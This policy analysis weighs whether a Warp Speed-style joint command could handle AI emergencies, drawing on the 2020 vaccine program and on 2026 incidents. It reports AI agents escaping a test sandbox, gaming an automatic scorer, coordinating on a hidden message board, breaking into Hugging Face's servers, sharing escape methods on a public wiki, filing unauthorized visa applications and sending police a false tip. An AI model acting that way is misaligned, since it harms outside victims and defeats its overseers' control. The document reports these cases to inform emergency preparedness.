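# Could a Joint Command Modeled on Operation Warp Speed Run an AI Emergency Response?

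## What was Operation Warp Speed, and what would copying it for AI mean?

Operation Warp Speed was a US government program to develop, manufacture and deliver COVID-19 vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it together from May 2020 until the change of administration in January 2021. Seven months after it began, regulators had authorized two vaccines; a new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Since then, people have regularly called for a Warp Speed for other problems, such as Alzheimer's disease, carbon removal and, lately, artificial intelligence.

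People use the phrase "Operation Warp Speed for AI" to mean two different things. Some want the government to help the country reach more powerful AI sooner. Others worry about an AI emergency, a fast-moving event in which an AI system, or people using one, causes or threatens serious harm that normal procedures cannot stop in time. Responding to such an emergency would require something like a joint command, a temporary body in which two or more departments pool staff, money and legal powers under one leadership for one task. Warp Speed was a joint command and it largely worked, so its record is the obvious evidence on whether a joint command could work again.

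### Two departments, two leaders

President Trump presented Operation Warp Speed in the White House Rose Garden on May 15, 2020. The goal was 300 million vaccine doses by January 2021, according to *Trump taps new team to develop, deploy COVID-19 vaccine*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center. The June edition of HHS's public fact sheet, *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* (2020), gave the same target. HHS had loosened it by December. The later edition of *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* called for only the "initial doses" by January and gave no date for the full 300 million.

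HHS brought the science and regulation. Its National Institutes of Health oversaw the trial protocols; its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies; and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a vaccine may go into use. The Defense Department brought planning and logistics, and its staff worked with HHS on supply, production and distribution. The best early account of that work is *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks on the executive branch for Congress. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction to expand the factories, and the program asked for sixteen defense personnel to do quality control at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own staff. Both departments signed contracts with the vaccine companies.

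The two department secretaries were formally in charge, but two other people ran the work. Moncef Slaoui, who had led the vaccines division of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was chief advisor and oversaw the science. General Gustave Perna of the Army was chief operating officer. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, says the pair had emergency authorities and an unrestricted budget, and could make most decisions without permission. Staff also told the Institute for Progress, the think tank that published *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), that the program's board could make decisions without White House clearance. The board reported to Jared Kushner, the president's senior adviser, who reported to the president.

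Operation Warp Speed's leaders discouraged people from mentioning their home agency in meetings, because they wanted everyone to work as one team and avoid the problems they had seen in interagency task forces. Each vaccine had its own coordination team, and an agency that wanted to talk to a manufacturer had to tell that team's leader first. Only the FDA was exempt, which kept the regulator outside the chain of command and free to judge the vaccines that the rest of the government was trying to speed up.

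Operation Warp Speed saved most of its time by overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. A vaccine maker usually finishes one stage of trials before paying for the next, since the later stages are expensive and the candidate may fail. Under Warp Speed, companies started manufacturing at scale while trials were still running, and every company that reached phase 3, the large trial that shows whether a vaccine works, did so before completing phase 1. One company told GAO that reviewing its phase 2 data took three weeks instead of the usual six months. All six companies still collected safety data from a small group of volunteers before moving on to thousands. The overlap increased the financial risk, because the factories might produce vaccine that didn't work, and the government agreed to carry much of that risk.

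The program backed six vaccine candidates based on three technologies, which raised the odds that at least one would succeed. Moderna, and Pfizer with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA, a molecule that instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. AstraZeneca and Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, put the instructions inside a different, disabled virus. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline used an older method, in which the vaccine contains the viral protein itself.

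This work was already under way before May 15. HHS had announced $456 million for Janssen's candidate on March 30 and up to $483 million for Moderna's on April 16, and Moderna had given its vaccine to the first volunteers a month before that. The joint command took over these efforts, gave them more money and put them under a single management.

### What it delivered, and at what price

The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's on December 18. Each showed about 95 percent efficacy in its trial. Americans outside the trials got their first shots on December 14.

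Vaccine supply lagged behind the science. In the Rose Garden, Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020. GAO found that the companies had released 63.7 million by January 31, 2021, about a fifth of the 300 million and about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna owed by the end of March. Few plants had room to fill and seal vials, and materials that once shipped within a week took four to twelve weeks. Warp Speed missed the June version of its goal by a wide margin but met the December version with a couple of weeks to spare. More doses were already on order. The Department of Defense's *Operation Warp Speed Timeline* (2021) lists the purchase of another 100 million from Pfizer on December 23, which with Moderna's contracts brought the total from the two companies to 400 million, enough for 200 million people at two doses each.

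Estimates of Operation Warp Speed's total cost vary. The two departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. Official accounts put the whole budget at $18 billion, according to D'Souza and colleagues, but two insiders, Robert Kadlec and Paul Mango, gave figures of $26 billion to $30 billion. Even the highest figure is little more than the damage the pandemic was doing to the United States each day, which one estimate put at $26 billion.

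Operation Warp Speed's benefits were very large, though the usual figures somewhat overstate them. The vaccines it funded averted an estimated 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in their first ten months, but that estimate compares having vaccines with having none. Some of those vaccines would have arrived later without the program. The first to be authorized came from Pfizer, which relied on the government least; the other five companies had contracts that committed the government to buy their vaccines even if the FDA rejected them. Nobody can say with much precision how many months Warp Speed itself saved.

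Operation Warp Speed also did not last. The new administration dropped the name in January 2021, according to GAO, and Slaoui left in February. D'Souza and colleagues judge that what remained soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedure and was slow to organize vaccines against new variants. The agencies, the companies and most of the science were the same as before, but the single leadership and the sense of emergency were gone.

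### Five conditions

Several groups have proposed tests for which problems suit the Warp Speed model. *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed* (Robertson and Wu 2023), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, sets out two: most of the people involved must agree on an urgent and specific goal, and the basic research must already exist. D'Souza and colleagues list five, including national importance and a commercial market too weak to do the job alone. All of these groups were considering inventions that the government might speed up, so they took for granted some things that an emergency commander could not, such as having the legal power to act.

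The record of 2020 suggests that a joint command needs five conditions: one countable goal, powers and money already provided by law, companies that want to take part, a scientific approach already available, and months to act. A joint command for AI would have to meet the same conditions or find substitutes for any it lacked.

Operation Warp Speed had a countable goal, vaccine doses, so the two departments, the six companies and the public could all see how far along it was and when the target slipped. The program also worked with the FDA and the companies to agree on common measures of success for the trials, so that no one had to argue at the end about what counted as a working vaccine. Robertson and Wu think curing cancer would not meet the requirement for a clear goal, even though nearly everybody wants it, because cancer is many diseases, each with its own research problem. For the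 Institute for Progress, the requirement is that what the government asks of industry be explicit, narrow and possible without a scientific breakthrough.

Slaoui and Perna could also begin without asking for a new kind of legal power. A statute already let the FDA authorize an unlicensed vaccine in a declared emergency. The departments could skip much of the normal purchasing procedure by using "other transaction agreements," and about $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went out that way. Under the Defense Production Act, they could tell suppliers to fill the vaccine makers' orders first, and they did so for 18 supply contracts. Congress had passed the CARES Act, a relief law worth over $2 trillion, in March, and through it and other laws directed almost $10 billion to the effort. The government used only mild compulsion, giving vaccine makers priority for supplies such as glass vials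 and plastic bags without forcing anyone to develop a vaccine.

It did not need to, because the drug companies wanted to take part. The government offered to pay for something they already knew how to do, and a company that succeeded was assured of a buyer.

The science Warp Speed relied on was older than most people realized at the time. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA as a medicine since the late 1980s, had used it successfully in animals, and had the genetic sequence of the new virus from January 10, 2020. D'Souza and colleagues draw a comparison with the Second World War from Kendall Hoyt's earlier history of vaccine programs. A wartime commission produced the first licensed American flu vaccine in under two years, building on a decade of work on how to isolate and grow the virus. Crash programs of the same period against anthrax and other exotic germs failed, despite urgency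 and money, because the underlying science was not there yet. In Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Alex Azar, who was health secretary during Warp Speed, argues against trying the method on Alzheimer's disease.

Last, Operation Warp Speed had time. Although the pandemic was killing thousands of people a week, a vaccine that arrived in December was still worth having, so a plan that started in May made sense. Officials conceived the program in April and didn't announce it until the middle of May. Its three-week data review was extraordinarily fast only compared with a six-month review.

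The five conditions come mostly from a single success, so some of them may not have been necessary. Comparison with other programs helps a little. D'Souza and colleagues list seven American "innovation missions" since 1942, though they caution that any such list is subjective, and they drew up the first version with the help of a chatbot. One of the seven is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan-era plan for a missile shield in space. It had presidential backing, a clear objective and about $63 billion in 2023 dollars, but it never put a working shield into orbit, largely because the technology was not ready. It therefore seems fair to treat the absence of any of the five conditions as a warning sign, but not to treat the presence of all five as a guarantee of success.

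### Who wants a Warp Speed for AI?

Many people in the AI debate prefer to invoke the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Kadlec, who helped design Warp Speed, confirmed in an interview that he and his colleagues modeled it on the Manhattan Project, with Slaoui and Perna in the roles of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves. The team nearly called it "Manhattan Project II".

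The best-known official proposal is about winning a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop and acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites both as signs that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. But Gibbons finds the comparison helpful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The president alone decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon, much as the head of a private company decides whether to release a powerful AI model.

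Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, uses the same fact about private companies to argue for a Warp Speed approach. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Laye describes a workshop of forecasters and policy experts who doubted that the government could run AI development directly, since the talent is in a handful of private labs. A partnership seemed more realistic. The government would define the goal and the tests for reaching it, help organize computing power, pay for a few ambitious research projects and protect the labs from foreign spies. Laye's goal is an automated AI researcher that makes ten years of progress in one, which he expected to see within a year if the government did its part. Like Warp Speed, the plan has a product and a deadline, but its purpose is to make AI more powerful as fast as possible.

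Two years earlier, Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) had proposed a different plan. The government would compel the leading AI companies to join a joint venture led by officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency. Ordinary commercial work could continue undisturbed, but companies building models somewhat beyond the state of the art would have to disclose their plans in confidence and accept outside audits. The riskiest training would happen only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks, so that a dangerous model could not escape onto the internet. The government would also spend several billion dollars on models more powerful than any company could justify building, to see early how they go wrong.

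Hammond's project does not fit neatly on either side, because it would build stronger AI for the sake of safety, before there was an emergency. Hammond calls the philosophy "proactive rather than reactive". The project would help an emergency commander by providing secure facilities and officials who already knew the companies' plans. But it has no procedure for when something goes wrong outside those facilities.

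In 2026, when several companies had just disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Joshua Saxe told CNN, "This feels like early COVID" (Gold, *‘It feels like early COVID’*). Saxe, who until that year was Meta's senior technical expert on AI security, was describing the atmosphere of emergency. He asked for government testing standards because the most advanced models "should be treated as dangerous materials", which is too little to count him as a supporter of a new Warp Speed. The Federation of American Scientists can't be counted as a supporter of one for AI either, since its memo names electric car chargers and space debris as candidates for the method and does not discuss AI.

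The most recent calls are also the closest to proposing an emergency response. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) is addressed to the White House AI task force that the administration announced in early October. Wasinger and Yang think the argument between safety and innovation is unlikely to be settled, and they want a defense in place in case everything else fails. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) calls for a Manhattan Project-scale response to the risks of AI. Craig Scott first made this argument at a policy summit in Ottawa in November.

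### Speeding AI up and responding to an emergency

A program like Laye's and an emergency command could have the same organization chart but do mostly opposite things. The program picks its own start date, pays companies to do more of what they already do, and delivers its product late if it fails. An emergency command has to start when someone else's actions, or possibly a piece of software, trigger the emergency, and it may have to tell a company to switch off its most valuable product. If it acts late, the harm has already happened, and a bigger purchase next quarter can't undo it.

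Speeding up AI development and responding to AI emergencies could also conflict. Officials who have spent a year helping a company meet a deadline are badly placed to order it to stop, and the company's managers will remember which goal the government seemed to care about more. Warp Speed avoided the worst of this by leaving the FDA outside the command. A single body responsible for both jobs in AI would need a similar regulator outside it.

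Warp Speed was a program to speed up work during an emergency, and it did not run the day-to-day response to COVID-19. The government already had plans for that, called Emergency Support Functions, which set out how federal agencies work together in a disaster. Emergency Support Function 8, which covers public health and medical services, went into effect early in the pandemic, before Warp Speed existed. A faithful copy for AI would therefore spend months developing a defense, perhaps a very useful one, while other people dealt with the emergency. A joint command that dealt with the emergency itself would be using Warp Speed's structure for a job that Warp Speed never had.

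## What kinds of AI emergency would it face, and how fast would they move?

Warp Speed had seven months between its launch and its first authorized vaccine. A joint command for AI might have less than a week, depending on what goes wrong. In what researchers call loss of control, an AI system could act against the intentions of its developer or operator, who cannot reliably stop or correct it. People could use AI to attack others by breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. A thief could copy one of the most capable models, or services that depend on AI could fail. In each case, a commander would need to know who is likely to notice first, how long there is to act, and what would end the emergency. The events of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about loss of control and cyberattacks, but for the other kinds of emergency we mostly have to reason from how they would work.

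### What counts as loss of control

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND Corporation report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that governments and companies were not very ready for such incidents. Experts did not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Developers did most of the monitoring themselves, testing models before release and watching them afterward, with limited checking by outsiders. Nobody had set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Somani and colleagues also warn that attempts to contain a system, by stopping it from acting or spreading further and removing it from wherever it has got in, may fail if it gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

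Existing definitions of loss of control don't settle when a command should act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) collected several in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research. A bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would count any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term for systems outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A command that used the senators' definition would respond to incidents every week, while one that used the Singapore definition might start too late to do anything.

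Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three grades. They rated 12 concrete scenarios from the literature for severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard the scenario is to interrupt). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain, and its economic damage falls below the threshold the Department of Homeland Security uses to identify national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control covers events as severe and permanent as human extinction. Stix and colleagues don't claim that the boundaries are exact. A joint command would matter most for bounded loss of control, since a company can usually handle a deviation itself and no one could respond after an extinction.

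The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven kinds of behavior to watch for, including deception, attempts to avoid shutdown and unauthorized acquisition of resources, and defines warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behavior appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, three or more of the behaviors in a single case, evidence of concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would make it easier to organize a response after it starts.

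### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best test of these ideas so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, and left off many of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the internet through a shared store of software packages, which they also turned into a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted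 roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

On Saturday, July 11, the intruding agents ran their first commands on a Hugging Face server. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data.

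Hugging Face noticed the break-in first, when its monitoring system, which uses AI to separate real alarms from noise, flagged it. Its staff then shut the intruder out. The agents' first action in its systems came early on July 9 and their last on the afternoon of July 13, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it still didn't know whose model had attacked it. The safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests to analyze the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. An emergency command would want such a model ready beforehand.

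OpenAI learned of its role in the attack on Hugging Face a week after the attack ended. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about odd activity in its own network led it to investigate, and on July 20 it realized that its agents were probably the intruders. By July 23 it had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It found one more version running and shut that down on July 29. These steps came too late to help end the attack. Hugging Face had cut off access, and Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped by the morning of July 12, when many of the test runs had ended, including those of the agents coordinating the attack.

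There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On July 4 the agents' activity crashed the software store. The security team rebuilt it, inadvertently wiping the board, and testing resumed. The leaders of the repair did not know the board existed. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause whatever is running unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

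By Apollo's grades, this looks like a deviation, with real harm that two companies contained. The Institute for Security and Technology's levels are harder to apply. The agents came out of a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they also showed marks of level 4: they tried to deceive the scorer, acquired resources without permission, coordinated to get around human control and did measurable harm. Officials using the institute's scale in July could have defended treating this as either a matter for more research (level 1) or an emergency (level 4).

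### Cases that went unnoticed for weeks

An alarm went off in the Hugging Face incident, but it was outside researchers who made another incident public on September 4. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages to a public German wiki over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways to escape their restricted environment, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI had stayed quiet about the incident for weeks.

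Three weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes visits to two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and the use of Census Bureau data. All of the information was public, and OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used the commission's credentials or changed anything. OpenAI learned of the visits while reviewing its models' past behavior. The research lab Transluce, working independently, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a crude hack on the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at several states' websites, but it could not clearly trace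 some of that activity to OpenAI.

Anthropic's case took longer to surface. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of the company's test models filed a visa application through the State Department's public web form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the department on October 8. The department had not processed any of the applications, and the activity had already stopped. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. White House officials responded by telling AI companies that they must report such incidents. Anthropic has since made its monitoring more thorough and hardened its training and testing environments, and by December it had revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After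 Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported the same problem. During one of its cybersecurity challenges, agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions on the open internet. The actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated, according to Scientific American.

The government-website and visa cases did little harm and ended without any emergency response. But the agents happened to be filling in forms and reading public data. If they had been doing something worse, they would presumably have been discovered just as late. There are also many incidents to sort through. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them. A joint command couldn't respond to more than a handful, so it would depend on someone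 else to pick out the ones that mattered.

### Attacks by people using AI

The victims of AI-assisted hacking and the security companies they hire usually notice it first, and the national picture emerges later. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre thought AI had made existing methods faster, cheaper and more persistent, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's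 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

No one could stop a wave like this all at once. A victim can remove an intruder in a few days, as Hugging Face did, but the attackers move on to the next victim, and no provider could cut off someone running an open model on their own computer. The wave would subside as potential victims fixed their systems, and perhaps as police caught some of the people behind it.

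It may also be hard to tell such an attack from a loss of control. For a week, Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions by an AI system but did not know which model had taken them. It guessed that an outside attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with none. The actions actually came from a test at OpenAI. A commander who had taken charge on July 13 would not have known whether to call the police or OpenAI, or whom to order to shut down the model.

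In a biological attack, AI might help someone design or make a pathogen, but doctors and public health laboratories would probably be the first to notice, days or weeks after the release, because infected people take time to fall ill. By then, switching off the model would not stop the outbreak. That would require isolation, treatment and vaccines, and could take months or years. Warp Speed fits this kind of AI emergency best, because the government would need vaccines whether or not AI had helped cause the epidemic.

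### Stolen models and failing services

Theft of model weights could be over before anyone knew about it. Whoever holds a copy can run the model and make more copies, so nothing really ends the emergency once the weights are stolen. The government could still try to find the thieves or prepare defenses against what the model can do. The developer's security staff would be the most likely to notice the theft, but they might not notice in time. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters on July 19, the same day that its alarm first went off. Somani and colleagues want governments to help strengthen the security around weights, which makes sense because nearly all the useful work in this kind of emergency comes before the theft.

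If services that depend on AI fail, their users notice within minutes. Normally only the developer or cloud company can fix the fault, and the emergency ends when the service comes back or people switch to something else. A joint command would have a role if the failure spread to hospitals, banks or the power supply. Stix and colleagues recommend checking for that kind of spread before connecting AI to other systems. They also point out that malfunctions would still occur even if researchers worked out how to give AI the right goals. A commander could cause this emergency while trying to stop another one, by ordering a developer to switch off a model that many essential services use.

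### Could the government create the command afterward?

The table compares Warp Speed with the cases from 2026.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Warp Speed's launch to the first authorized vaccine | about 7 months |
| First commands on a Hugging Face server to control across several clusters | under 13 hours |
| First to last action inside Hugging Face's systems | 4.5 days |
| First action there to OpenAI's realizing its agents were involved | 11 days |
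| First signs that OpenAI staff saw to the same realization | about 8 weeks |
| First visa application to Anthropic's discovery | 4 months or more |
| AI-assisted hacking wave | from September, still under way in December |

The better comparison is the few weeks Warp Speed took to set up its command, because most of the seven months went into making vaccines. Even a few weeks is too long for a case like Hugging Face. If the government had founded a joint command on the day the company disclosed the intrusion, the command would have started work three days after the intruder's last action.

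Even a command that already existed in July might not have done much better, because nobody who could have called on it knew what was happening. The OpenAI staff who saw the early signs in May did not get their significance across to the people who led the response in July, so it seems optimistic to expect that the news would have reached Washington. The delay came mainly from poor communication, which new legal powers would not have fixed.

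A standing command could have helped once the victim raised the alarm. Hugging Face's investigation had found the network name of OpenAI's software store, and OpenAI had preserved files containing Hugging Face's stolen credentials. The two companies connected this evidence on July 20. An office that received both companies' reports might have done so several days sooner, and would have known whom to ask about other victims.

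Slow emergencies are the main argument for waiting. The hacking wave had been building for about three months by early December, longer than Warp Speed needed to get organized. If ordinary security practice stops nearly all of the attacks, a large program to fix the computers of hospitals and water companies could start in January and still prevent a lot of harm. A late start could similarly still help in an epidemic.

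But it's hard to tell when a slow emergency begins. The British and FBI warnings each came about two months after the rise began, counting from October for the FBI's. In 2020 the government could point to a declared emergency and a daily death count to persuade everyone that normal procedures weren't enough. A rise in hacking that uses familiar methods looks for a long time like a temporary increase that existing agencies can handle. Yet each attack on a hospital or company still unfolds within hours or days.

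The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which raises a similar problem. The Hugging Face case developed gradually for two months and then very fast over one weekend. Those two months would have been plenty of time to act, but only for someone who understood the early signs.

A better case for creating a command afterward is that small incidents may come before large ones. OpenAI calls the July intrusion a "warning shot". If the next serious event is a bounded loss of control, a command set up in response to this year's deviations would already be in place. The White House did announce its AI task force less than three months after Hugging Face's disclosure. But this approach relies on luck, since nothing guarantees enough time between the warning and the disaster. It also requires that people can still contain the disaster when they discover it, which Somani and colleagues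 doubt for a system that has already gained control of significant resources.

It seems, then, that a command created from scratch would come too late for a fast loss of control or a theft, but could still help in a long wave of attacks or an epidemic. Warp Speed added most of its money and people as it went along, and an AI command could do the same. Before an emergency, it would need only an office that takes reports at any hour, staff who can judge them, and an agreed threshold for calling in everyone else. Stix and colleagues similarly call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Even with this preparation, the first decision to pause a model would usually fall to the engineers running it, who have half an hour under OpenAI's new rule.

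## Which agencies could be paired?

The people who take the first reports of an AI emergency, and the people they call in, would have to come from existing departments. Choosing the departments was fairly easy in 2020 because HHS knew vaccines and the companies that made them, and the Defense Department could run a large operation.

For AI, the counterpart of HHS would be an agency that can examine frontier models (the most capable ones) and that developers trust enough to call when something goes wrong. The counterpart of the Defense Department is harder to identify. During the Hugging Face intrusion, the useful work was tracing the intruder, cutting off its access, warning other possible victims and fixing the flaws it had used. Much of this was done over a weekend, and none of it required transporting supplies. Four departments and the Director of National Intelligence could each do part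 of this work.

### What each agency would bring

The government's best-known specialists in testing AI models work at the Commerce Department's CAISI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and this fall was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). CAISI has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. According to Gold, much of the industry thinks CAISI should be the government's natural point of contact. This may be partly because CAISI can't order developers to do anything.

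CAISI is also tiny, with roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Commerce hired and fired one CAISI director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been filling in. Partners do some of CAISI's work. In October, the company Scale published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, which it had made with CAISI for government agencies, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

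Commerce's other relevant office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, controls exports. In June the department used that power to restrict two of Anthropic's models, so it has at least one way to compel a developer.

The Energy Department has many scientists and powerful computers. Its 17 national laboratories employ over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill that never became law. The department maintains the nuclear stockpile partly through simulations on classified computers, so it has long experience running powerful machines in secret. In November 2025, Trump also put it in charge of building the platform for the Genesis Mission, which combines federal supercomputers and scientific data for AI research. The mission's aims include faster scientific discovery and American technological leadership, CIO Dive reported.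 The platform would help in an emergency, but the department's main AI program exists to speed up research.

The Energy Department's nuclear emergency teams may be more useful as a model than as a resource. They send scientists at short notice to find and disable a nuclear device, and many of them have ordinary jobs at the department's laboratories the rest of the time. An AI command could recruit the same way, since it would need far more experts during an emergency than it could keep busy between emergencies.

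The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, breaks codes, spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In September it was planning five new mission centers, including one for AI, with work to start in October (DiMolfetta, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, 2026). Cyber Command carries out military operations in computer networks, including attacks on foreign ones, and the same officer traditionally leads it and the NSA. The department's research agency, DARPA, has paid teams to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. Those systems would help against a hacking wave lasting months, but DARPA funds research and has no responders to send.

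Homeland Security has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend themselves and recover from attacks. CISA can give civilian federal agencies binding instructions about their own systems, but it can mostly only advise private companies. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to lead the agency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), also part of Homeland Security, has no special knowledge of AI but knows how to work with state governments when the power or water goes off.

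The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the spy agencies and could help establish whether a foreign government was behind an attack or a theft. That might not have helped Hugging Face, since its intruder came from a test in California. The current director, Jay Clayton, has a larger role in AI than the job usually involves because he took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

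Two detailed proposals would build up CAISI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, strengthening links among the agencies that would respond to an incident, and holding regular exercises with the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* goes further, proposing a "CAISI+" with its own emergency directorate. Its director could warn the president directly and call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees.

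The federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 200,000 in one of xAI's clusters, but the facility housing them would have to be secure enough to keep out a hostile government's hackers. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, so the facility would become another place they could be stolen from. Reaching full capacity would take more than 18 months. That delay is probably a bigger obstacle than money, since even the high estimate is small next to Warp Speed's budget.

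### How current policy divides the work

The main document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House issued on June 2, 2026. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of assessing frontier models. They must consult Commerce, through NIST, but don't have to give it any of the work. The order doesn't explain the Treasury's role, but the reason may be that banks are an obvious target for hackers.

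The three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can hack, and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting specified officials, none of whom are from Commerce. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this can be read as permission for a mandatory license. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

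This arrangement would have done little about the incidents of 2026. It measures hacking ability, which matters a great deal, but a model that could help make a pathogen or that tends to get around its operators' restrictions needs other tests. The 30 days also come just before release, whereas OpenAI's agents got out during the company's own testing.

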